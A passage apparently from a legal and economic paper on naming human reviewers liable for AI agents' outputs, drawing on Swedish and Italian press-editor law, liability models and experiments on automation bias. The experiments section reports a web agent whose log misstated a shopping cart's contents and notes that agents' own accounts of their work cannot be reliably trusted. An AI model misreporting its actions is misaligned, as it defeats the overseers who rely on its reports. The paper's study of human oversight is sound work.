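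The named editor is little help to people listed in these databases. Under the constitution, courts can punish abuse of press freedom or award damages for it only on grounds the constitution provides. Funcke counts 19 offences that an editor of a protected database can commit, including defamation and incitement but not breaches of data protection rules. If the companies are right about their exemption, someone who objects to a searchable record of an old conviction can therefore find out who is responsible for the site but has no claim under the GDPR.

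In its 2017 bill, the Swedish Government proposed allowing ordinary laws to ban certain searchable collections of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and criminal convictions, where they posed a particular risk to privacy. The dispute continued, and in 2024 some Swedish courts began refusing to hand over judgments in bulk, arguing that releasing them would violate the GDPR. That March, Attunda District Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Swedish exemption was compatible with EU law. A government inquiry presented its own proposals in November.

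The Swedish Supreme Court's *GDPR and the Criminal Judgments I* (2025), decided on 25 February 2025, concerns a company that had asked for many judgments and other documents from criminal cases. The court largely sided with the lower courts. It held that secrecy applied because of the GDPR, even though the constitution protected the company's activities. Because the company did journalistic work, it could have the documents, but only with reservations, which limit what it may do with them. In a companion case decided the same day, the Swedish Supreme Court (2025) ordered Umeå District Court to release documents to the company Trobar with a proviso.

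These decisions leave the certificates in place and restrict the supply of documents instead. That is a sensible way for a court to limit the damage, but it does not affect the records the companies already hold. Otto had argued for going further. She concluded that even if the search companies have some journalistic purpose, their business as a whole does not qualify for the GDPR's journalism exemption, so they would have to follow the GDPR's rules to carry on. Changing the constitution takes longer because Parliament must approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between. The first election after the inquiry reported was in September 2026.

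This episode matters for lawmakers who want designated humans for AI agents, because the search companies complied with the requirement to name someone and gained far more from it than they gave up. The labelling exemption in the EU's AI Act is a much smaller reward of the same kind. A larger reward gives a company more reason to name a person, regardless of what that person actually does. It would be safer to make naming someone an extra duty and leave every other claim against the deployer intact.

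### Two Italian editors in Strasbourg

Italian prosecutors have pursued editors for failing to supervise, and two of these cases reached the European Court of Human Rights. Both concern article 57 of the Italian penal code, and the court's judgments describe in unusual detail what an editor failed to check.

Maurizio Belpietro edited the daily *Il Giornale*. On 7 November 2004 it printed an article by a senator identified only as R.I. in the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Belpietro c. Italie* (2013). The senator described a long "war" by prosecutors in Palermo against the carabinieri, Italy's military police, over how to fight the Mafia. Among other things, he suggested that the prosecutors had failed to investigate 44 politicians and businessmen and had let an informer go on committing murders. Two of the prosecutors, Guido Lo Forte and Giancarlo Caselli, complained of defamation.

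The senator never stood trial, because the Senate declared that parliamentary immunity covered his article. The Milan trial court acquitted Belpietro in 2007 because it considered the article legitimate criticism with only minor inaccuracies. The appeal court reversed the acquittal in 2009, gave him a suspended four-month prison sentence, and ordered him and the publisher to pay the two prosecutors a total of 110,000 euros, plus costs.

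The appeal judges faulted Belpietro for not considering that the author, a senator, had been attacking the same prosecutors for years and had final convictions for defamation. They also held him responsible for the presentation, which made matters worse. The paper had printed a photograph of a carabinieri general, Mario Mori, with a caption about his "persecution".

Belpietro argued in Strasbourg that it was not his job to censor an elected politician. The court disagreed, reasoning that an editor must refuse defamatory material even when its author sits in parliament, or members of parliament could publish any insult connected with their work. It found no conflict between article 57 and freedom of expression. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2013), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Belpietro v Italy*, considered this the more controversial part of the judgment. In Weimar Germany, parties had given the editor's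 post to members of parliament so that nobody could be punished. In Belpietro's case only the author had immunity, and excusing the editor as well would have left the two prosecutors with only the company to hold responsible.

The court did object to the prison sentence. Even a suspended term can deter journalists from covering matters of public interest, so the court allows prison for press offences only in exceptional cases, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. Failing to supervise a defamatory article was not such a case. Italy had to pay Belpietro 10,000 euros in compensation and 5,000 in costs.

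The facts in Alessandro Sallusti's case were worse. He edited *Libero*, a daily that sold about 125,000 copies. On 17 February 2007 another newspaper, *La Stampa*, suggested that a 13-year-old girl's parents and a judge had forced her to have an abortion. The same day, the national news agency and two public television channels reported that nobody had pressured her. *Libero* still printed the false version the next morning, in two articles. One carried a journalist's name. In the other, an unknown author who signed as "Dreyfus" wrote that if the death penalty existed, the parents, the gynaecologist and the judge would have deserved it.

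According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sallusti v. Italy* (2019), the trial court convicted Sallusti of failing to supervise the signed article and, as head of the newspaper, of defamation itself for the pseudonymous one. It fined him 5,000 euros. The appeal court thought this too lenient, partly because he had earlier convictions, and added an unsuspended 14-month prison sentence. Sallusti served 21 days under house arrest before Italy's president converted the rest into a fine of 15,532 euros.

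Sallusti told the Strasbourg court that he was absent on the day of publication and knew nothing about the article. He also blamed the prosecutor for not finding out who "Dreyfus" was. Neither argument helped him, as the court held that the head of a newspaper cannot be exempt from the duty to control its articles, and noted that nobody had checked whether the information was true. But it again found the prison sentence disproportionate and awarded him 12,000 euros, plus 5,000 in costs.

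In both cases a careful editor could have found the problem quickly. The senator's convictions were known, and the correction about the girl had been on national television the day before. The judgments therefore firmly support punishing an editor who skips an easy check. They are much less informative about an error that would take days to find, and the court did not have to consider how many other articles either editor was responsible for that day.

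Italy was slow to change its law. In October 2024 the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) was still making submissions about how it was carrying out the Belpietro judgment and related ones. One of the related cases concerns a third editor, Brindani, who was also convicted of failing to control an article.

Italy's Constitutional Court had by then dealt with part of the problem. In 2020 it gave parliament a year to reform the penalties for defamation. When parliament did not act, the court struck down the section of the 1948 press law that required both prison and a fine for anyone who used the press to accuse a person of a specific act (judgment no. 150 of 2021). It kept the penal code's choice between prison and a fine, but limited prison to exceptionally serious cases, such as incitement to violence or a campaign of accusations that those responsible know to be false. An editor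 who merely failed to read an article can hardly fall into that category.

The same limit would apply to a European law that threatened designated humans with prison for what an AI agent publishes. The law could still impose fines, but an employer can pay them. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, also warned Italy that very high fines can intimidate journalists almost as much as prison. Because this limit comes from freedom of expression, it would not obviously protect someone who let an agent freeze the wrong bank accounts.

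Most editors probably fear losing their job more than a fine of 5,000 euros. Sallusti said that his conviction led to a three-month suspension from the profession and forced him to resign as editor of another newspaper. He had reason to emphasise these losses, and the Strasbourg court rejected his claim for financial compensation as unsubstantiated.

### AI text under an editor's name

In April 2023 the cover of the German weekly *Die Aktuelle* advertised a first interview with the former racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. The magazine revealed inside the issue that an AI chatbot had invented his answers. The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor-in-chief within days. Schumacher's family later obtained 200,000 euros in compensation.

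The magazine chose to print something it knew was invented, so more time for checking would not have prevented it. The case does show that it is easy to establish who is responsible when the editor and publisher are known. But an employer punished the editor and a company paid the family, and neither would appear in a count of criminal convictions.

Ars Technica failed to check invented quotations it attributed to Scott Shambaugh. The site could have compared them with his blog post in a few minutes, much as *Libero* could have looked at the previous day's news. Here too, the consequences came quickly and without a court. This is possible because newsrooms publish corrections, use bylines and have readers who complain. A company whose agent handles loan accounts has none of these unless it creates them.

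If AI text does reach a criminal court, the closest Italian precedent is the case over the "Dreyfus" article. Because the author was unknown, the court treated the editor as the person who defamed the judge. A court could do the same to an editor who publishes an AI agent's article. The analogy is incomplete, because "Dreyfus" was presumably a human being who meant what he or she wrote. Likewise, in Belpietro's case, the Italian government argued that the senator's immunity only prevented his punishment and did not mean that no defamation had taken place. With an AI author, the defence could still object that nobody had committed an offence.

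Belpietro's case offers prosecutors a better argument. The appeal court expected him to take extra care because he knew, or should have known, that this author had a record of defaming people. Anyone who publishes AI text today knows that language models sometimes invent facts and quotations. By the same reasoning, an editor who prints a chatbot's claims about a named person without checking them would find it hard to argue that he didn't expect errors.

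## Theory of when personal liability makes a reviewer careful

Alessandro Sallusti's newspaper could have caught its false story by spending a few minutes checking the previous day's news. Many faults take longer to find, and a reviewer with hundreds of AI outputs to approve has to decide how long to spend on each. Economists who study accident law treat this as a trade-off between the burden of taking care and the expected penalty for not taking it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of this kind, in which taking more care makes an accident less likely but is a burden to the person. The same reasoning applies to a designated human who approves an AI agent's outputs.

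### How long a self-interested reviewer would look

Suppose the reviewer spends t minutes on each output and notices a fault, if there is one, with probability

p(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

The number k measures how easy faults are to find. If k is 0.3, one minute of checking catches 26% of faults, and each further minute catches 26% of those that remain. Let q be the share of outputs that are faulty, e the chance that somebody traces an escaped fault to the reviewer and punishes them for it, L the size of the sanction, and w what a minute of checking costs the reviewer in effort or in other work left undone. A reviewer who cares only about these costs will minimise

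wt + q(1 − p(t))eL

Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it reduces the expected penalty by more than w. The best time is therefore

t* = (1/k) ln(qkeL/w)

If qkeL/w is 1 or less, even the first moment of checking costs more than it saves, so the reviewer does best to approve everything without reading it.

The following numbers are invented. One output in 100 is faulty, k is 0.3, an escaped fault has a 2% chance of leading to punishment, the sanction is 50,000 euros and a minute of review costs 1 euro. The reviewer then spends about 3.7 minutes on each output, catches two thirds of the faults and reviews about 131 outputs in a 480-minute day.

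With a 2% chance of punishment, a sanction of 50,000 euros amounts to an expected penalty of 1,000 euros per escaped fault. Since only 1 output in 100 is faulty, the expected penalty for approving an output unchecked is only 10 euros. The reviewer weighs that 10 euros against the minutes a check would take. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Minutes per output | Faults caught | Outputs in eight hours |
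|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 67% | 131 |
| Chance of punishment falls to 0.5% | 0 | None | No limit from checking |
| Agent becomes ten times as reliable | 0 | None | No limit from checking |
| Faults become three times as hard to find (k = 0.1) | 0 | None | No limit from checking |
| Sanction doubles to 100,000 euros | 6.0 | 83% | 80 |
| Better tools make faults twice as easy to find (k = 0.6) | 3.0 | 83% | 161 |
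| Every escaped fault leads to punishment | 16.7 | 99% | 29 |

The more reliable agent is the most awkward case for supporters of a designated human. With the original agent, about 3.3 faults per 1,000 outputs escape the reviewer. With the better agent and no checking, 1 per 1,000 does. But a reviewer who doesn't check also no longer limits how many outputs the deployer can run. If the deployer goes from 131 outputs a day to 1,000, escaped faults rise from about one every two days to one a day, all with a human's approval.

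Opacity has a similar effect. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and notes that researchers still can't reliably tell whether an agent accurately reports what it "knows". A reviewer who can't trust the agent's own explanation has to find faults in some slower way, which lowers k. In the example, when faults are three times as hard to find, the reviewer stops checking altogether, although the threatened sanction is the same.

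Doubling the sanction and doubling k raise the detection rate by the same amount, but the reviewer needs half as much time when k is doubled through better tools. Most of the quantities in the formula are also outside the reviewer's control. The deployer picks the agent and its settings, which determine q. It also provides the logs and tools that affect k, keeps the records that make tracing possible, and sets the reviewer's other workload. The reviewer chooses only t, and sometimes can't choose that either. In the loan-servicing example, the reviewer had 96 seconds per proposal, enough to catch 38% of faults if k is 0.3. Multiplying the sanction by ten would make such a reviewer want to spend 11 minutes on each proposal, but wouldn't give them any more time to do so.

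### What the formula leaves out

Many people check things because they would be ashamed not to, and unlike a legal sanction, this motive doesn't depend on anybody tracing the fault. In the version of the example with a 0.5% chance of punishment, the reviewer does no checking. If that reviewer would mind an escaped fault as much as losing 500 euros, whether or not anyone else found out, they would spend 2.7 minutes on each output and catch more than half of the faults. A modest amount of conscience can therefore lead to more checking than a large fine that hardly anyone pays. The studies of signatures bear on whether putting a name to something produces such feelings.

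A mistake harms a reviewer's reputation only if others find out about it, but customers and colleagues can react without proof that would satisfy a court, and an employer can't reimburse the reviewer for the harm.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer can take as long as they like and must eventually approve or reject on the merits. But a reviewer with the power to refuse can also reject an output without reading it. In the original example, the best possible check still costs the reviewer about 7 euros per output, counting time and the remaining risk. If rejecting an output costs them less than that, it is in their interest to reject every output. Liability can therefore produce too much caution as well as too little, as with the Swedish editors who might delete lawful articles to save trouble.

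### A penalty larger than the person can pay

In the table, the reviewer who faces punishment for every escaped fault checks for 16.7 minutes. If each escaped fault costs its victim 50,000 euros, this is also the socially optimal checking time, because the reviewer's penalty equals the victim's loss. When only 2% of escaped faults lead to punishment, the obvious correction is to raise the penalty fiftyfold, to 2.5 million euros. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) uses the same calculation, harm divided by the probability of detection, to set the penalty a company should face even when it has met all its duties to police its staff.

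A company may be able to pay 2.5 million euros, but most employees can't. Shavell calls people who can't pay the full amount they are liable for "judgment proof". Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they lose everything in either case. Shavell proves that under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and that once assets pass some threshold, care increases with them.

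In the invented example, a reviewer who owns less than about 16,700 euros won't check anything, however large the official sanction. One who owns 30,000 euros will spend about two minutes on each output and catch 44% of faults. Raising the sanction from 50,000 euros to 5 million doesn't change either figure.

This matters a great deal when a rich company names an employee. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 1 million euros, which the company could easily pay, and the named employee has savings of 30,000 euros. Under a rule of sole responsibility like Sweden's, if the victim has no claim against the company, the victim recovers at most 3% of the loss. The company also loses its financial reason to buy a better agent or hire more reviewers. Naming the employee has neither effect if the company stays liable.

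At 131 outputs a day, the reviewer in this example can expect a 50,000-euro sanction about once every 115 working days, or roughly twice a year. No sensible person with assets to lose would accept those terms without much higher pay. A company unwilling to pay that much could end up with a stand-in of the kind newspapers once employed.

Shavell considers several remedies. Compulsory liability insurance ensures that victims get paid, but full cover removes the insured person's reason to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. An employer's promise to pay an employee's fines has the same effect on the employee, unless the employer watches the work closely. Criminal punishment can deter people who have no money, though prison is costly for society. Lawmakers can also extend liability to a party that has assets and can control the person who causes the harm, such as an employer.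 This last remedy seems the obvious choice for a designated human at a large company.

### Gatekeepers who work for the company they guard

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. For example, an accountant may stop a fraud by refusing to certify false accounts, because investors won't buy the shares without the certificate.

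A designated human can be a gatekeeper only if an output cannot go out without their approval, so someone the company merely lists as a contact doesn't qualify. Auditors have a reason to avoid saying no, since their clients pay them, but an accounting firm with many clients can survive losing one. Employees, especially junior ones, are under more pressure because they have one employer and may lose their whole income by saying no too often.

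Adding a gatekeeper is worthwhile only if it prevents harm more cheaply than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that this is very hard to establish, because gatekeeper liability has to improve on what the liability of the wrongdoer and the firm already achieves. In the invented example, each fault caught costs about 550 euros of the reviewer's time. If changing the agent's settings could prevent faults for 50 euros each, the company should do that first. If the agent were ten times as reliable and the reviewer still spent 3.7 minutes on each output, each catch would cost 5,500 euros. That might be well worth paying to catch a wrongly frozen bank account, but not a misspelt product description.

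### The moral crumple zone

The models assume that the person punished chose to be careless, which isn't true of an operator in a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs blame in the same way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

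Her main example from the road is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

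A preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, published two months later, described failures in the software, which had not recognised the pedestrian correctly. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features whenever the car drove itself. According to Elish, those features would have been expected to stop the car in time. The driver had not made the decision to disable them and could not have corrected it from her seat.

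Later events mostly matched Elish's prediction about who would take the blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In its final report that year, the Safety Board gave the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

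The design was not solely to blame, since she could have watched the road and braked. But her case is also a problem for the simple model, which assumes that people can choose to be attentive at any moment if the incentive is strong enough. She risked another person's life and prison, a far heavier sanction than any fine, and still looked away. Elish cites research on pilots which found that awareness generally declines as automation increases, so a person may be unable to stay attentive even when it is plainly in their interest. Experiments on people who check machines give a better idea than the model of how much attention to expect.

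Elish also finds a legal counterpart to the designated human in aviation, where a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. On paper, that meets the main condition that press laws set for a responsible editor. But Elish argues that pilots have kept the responsibility while sharing more and more control with software.

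A reviewer with full power to reject an agent's output could still make the wrong decision if the agent's report is misleading. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly a plane that had mostly flown itself. One pilot pushed the controls forward while another pulled back, and the design gave neither any physical sign of what the other was doing. Lowering the nose was the right correction, but it set off the stall warning again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had the authority and physical power to save it, but the information they received made the right action look wrong.

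Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Technicians had operated the machine, but the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. This early investigation is a reason to worry about naming a responsible person in advance, which gives people someone to blame before an investigation has started. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can protect passengers well and still divide blame unfairly.

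### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that human gets the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the software.

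The loan-servicing agent shows how this could happen. A regulator might refuse to let a bank's software freeze accounts without a human decision, but agree once the bank adds a reviewer. At the invented fault rate of 1%, three of 300 daily proposals would be faulty. A reviewer with 96 seconds for each proposal would catch about one of the three, so the bank would wrongly freeze about two accounts a day that it would not have been allowed to freeze without the reviewer.

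Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, with public review before adoption. For a designated human, the deployer would have to measure the share of errors the reviewer catches under a realistic workload before anyone accepted liability. This requirement is sensible and would probably end many proposals for human review.

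Green's argument is weaker where the same flawed system would be used without a reviewer. Companies don't usually need permission to let an agent write blog posts or send e-mails, so a reviewer doesn't legitimise anything that was previously forbidden. Even a detection rate of 38% then prevents some harm, provided that nobody treats the reviewer's approval as a guarantee.

### What a named person could change

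Supporters of naming someone can reply that these critics describe people without power. A designated human who can refuse to approve outputs can also bargain. If there are 300 outputs a day and checking each takes 3.7 minutes, they can show the company that the work requires more than 18 hours a day, and tell it to hire two more reviewers, improve the logs or run the agent less. In the model, the person would then control more than t.

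If the company pays for the harm, it has good reason to listen to the designated human. If the designated human alone is liable, replacing a difficult employee with an obliging one is cheaper than hiring two more. To have real authority, the designated human therefore needs some protection against dismissal and a company that remains liable, not just a job title.

Company liability alone can also fail, because companies act through employees who may not care. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. It has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee is careful. Being careful costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. The company is liable for all the harm, but the worst it can do to the employee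 is withhold a wage of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, an expected loss of less than $1,000, so the employee isn't careful.

Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident. The employee then stands to lose about $133,000. Three percent of that is $4,000, so the employee takes care. The company gains as well. It has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would deduct the fine from the company's liability, so that the fine and the remaining liability add up to the harm. They see no benefit in making the company pay more, because it already has enough reason to encourage care.

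This is the best theoretical case for a designated human, but it assumes that preventing the accident depends on an employee's care. A company that runs an AI agent can often prevent it by changing the agent instead. The example also assumes the employee has $100,000 that the state can collect and the company can't. Arlen and Kraakman point out that lawmakers need company liability partly because individuals can't pay and because it gives the company a reason to screen, monitor and investigate its employees. Personal and company liability seem to work best together.

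Polinsky and Shavell recommend that the company be strictly liable, so that its prices reflect the harm it causes. They recommend punishing the employee only for negligence, meaning a failure to take a set level of care. Because meeting the standard removes the whole risk of punishment, people will do more to meet it than they would to reduce the risk a little. In the invented example, strict liability leads the reviewer to check for 3.7 minutes. The same reviewer would meet a negligence standard of up to 7 minutes of proper checking, and a 7-minute check would catch 88% of faults. When the chance of punishment is only 0.5%, strict liability produces no checking, but a negligence standard could still produce a check of up to two and a half minutes.

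A negligence rule would also expose an impossible workload. Reviewing 300 outputs a day for seven minutes each would take 35 hours, so the reviewer would have to refuse most of them or fall short of the standard, and a court could see from the schedule that the company had left no other choice. But a log of approvals can't prove that the reviewer was careful, so a court would learn more from how many planted faults the reviewer had caught that month.

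## Experiments on people checking machine output

The formula for a self-interested reviewer used an invented number for how easily a check finds faults. Psychologists have measured how many machine errors people catch, first with students in flight simulators in the 1990s and more recently with doctors and programmers who use language models. The rates vary widely, but most are far lower than a person legally responsible for the missed errors would want.

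### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

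The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, a detection rate of about 59% (Skitka's discussion section gives 65%). Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges, missed an average of only 0.18, a detection rate of 97%. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

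Overall, the students with the aid still did better, giving 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. Aviation Today (2000) described the experiment as a warning about cockpit design, although an employer who counted only errors would have bought the aid. The warning matters more than the overall score to a designated human, because a court would judge that person on the events the machine got wrong.

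The students weren't especially trusting of the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 students, but it gives some encouragement to supporters of naming a responsible person, since naming is meant to stop people from offloading responsibility.

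In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either kind of error, perhaps because the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and this experiment suggests that such awareness helps people resist a wrong instruction but doesn't help them notice a missing one.

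In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people check a machine too little when other tasks compete for their attention. They found that both experts and beginners do this, and that practice alone doesn't correct it. A designated human who approves outputs between meetings also has other tasks competing for their attention.

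### Rare faults

Unlike Skitka's aid, a good AI agent rarely goes wrong, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for weapons in artificial baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

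Fewer faults escape review when the agent is more reliable, even though reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Suppose those miss rates applied to an agent's work. If half of 1,000 outputs were faulty, the reviewer would miss 35 of the 500 faults (7%). If 1% were faulty, the reviewer would miss three of the 10 (30%). The agent's faults would fall fiftyfold, but the faults that escape review would fall only about twelvefold, because the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

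*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from harmless objects about as well as when targets were more common, but they required more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners raised this threshold about as much as novices did. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average probably exaggerates the effect somewhat.

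A higher threshold for flagging faults is partly sensible, because if one output in a hundred is faulty, an output that looks slightly odd is probably fine. The higher threshold becomes a mistake when missing a fault, such as a wrongly frozen bank account, does far more harm than a needless second look.

Other causes of misses are easier to address. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last response. They had got used to pressing "absent" and pressed it too soon. A company could easily give its checkers the same chance by holding each approved output for a minute before sending it. The delay would help less with lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), who tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, consider these lapses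 the main cause of misses.

People also seem more likely to miss rarer kinds of fault. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could therefore catch an agent's usual date errors but miss an invented quotation that appears once in a thousand articles. This is an extrapolation, because nearly all of this research uses pictures, and someone reading an agent's report doesn't know in advance what a fault will look like.

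### Doctors with bad advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that there was no real AI product, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, the rarity of errors can't explain the result.

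More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

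Doctors given only sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given recommendations of which half contained planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound half, they got about 62% right on the half with errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when working without help.

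Some results point the other way. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors made 1,680 diagnoses before and after getting help from a language model. They corrected 435 wrong diagnoses, left another 437 wrong, and never abandoned a right one. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is decent evidence that the doctors didn't copy its text. Neither study planted errors, though, so they are weaker evidence of what doctors do when the model is badly wrong.

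### Programmers and other users of agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a designated human's job. Each of the 36 participants had an AI agent carry out six small Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining why. In the other two, it had a defect that the checks didn't catch, such as a mishandled refund. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

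Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. In 34 of the 43 failures where participants rated their confidence that the code was right, they gave it four or five out of five. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is consistent with longer checks catching more defects, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

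Scrutiny seems to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but an agent with a 1% fault rate produces about a hundred good outputs between failures, so any extra scrutiny prompted by the last failure will normally have faded.

Another problem for users of web agents is that they often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company work with an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and added two side dishes to the order. The agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Ten of 12 attempts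 to determine whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money ended with a wrong answer. In the paper's later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, caught and fixed each error when a person worked with a team of AI agents on three real X-ray experiments. The human caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the other. The agents also checked one another and sometimes caught an error first, so these rates don't measure how many errors the human would have caught alone. The rates also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

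### A year of approvals

A designated human who reviews 300 outputs a day for 220 working days a year checks 66,000 outputs. If 1% of them are faulty, that makes 660 faults a year. A reviewer who catches 70% of the faults misses 198, and one who catches 30% misses 462.

The table applies rates from the experiments to the same 660 faults. The tasks differ too much from one another and from real approval work for these numbers to be forecasts.

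| People and task | Faults caught | Faults let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Students, events the aid missed (Skitka) | 59% | About 270 |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | About 360 |
| Programmers, silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | About 400 |
| Students, wrong instructions (Skitka) | 35% | About 430 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | About 530 |
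| Human among AI agents (*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*) | 12% to 26% | About 490 to 580 |

False alarms add to the difficulty. If the reviewer with the 70% detection rate also rejects 2% of sound outputs, about 1,300 rejections a year would be mistaken and 462 justified. Colleagues would find that nearly three in four rejections were mistaken, and the reviewer would be under pressure to reject fewer outputs.

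### Why AI helped in breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can check well together comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

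The Swedish trial's result seems to conflict with Dratsch's because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion, while the Swedish trial measured how many cancers the radiologists and the AI found together. A team can do well overall and still be bad at resisting wrong suggestions, as happened with Skitka's students when the aid raised their total score.

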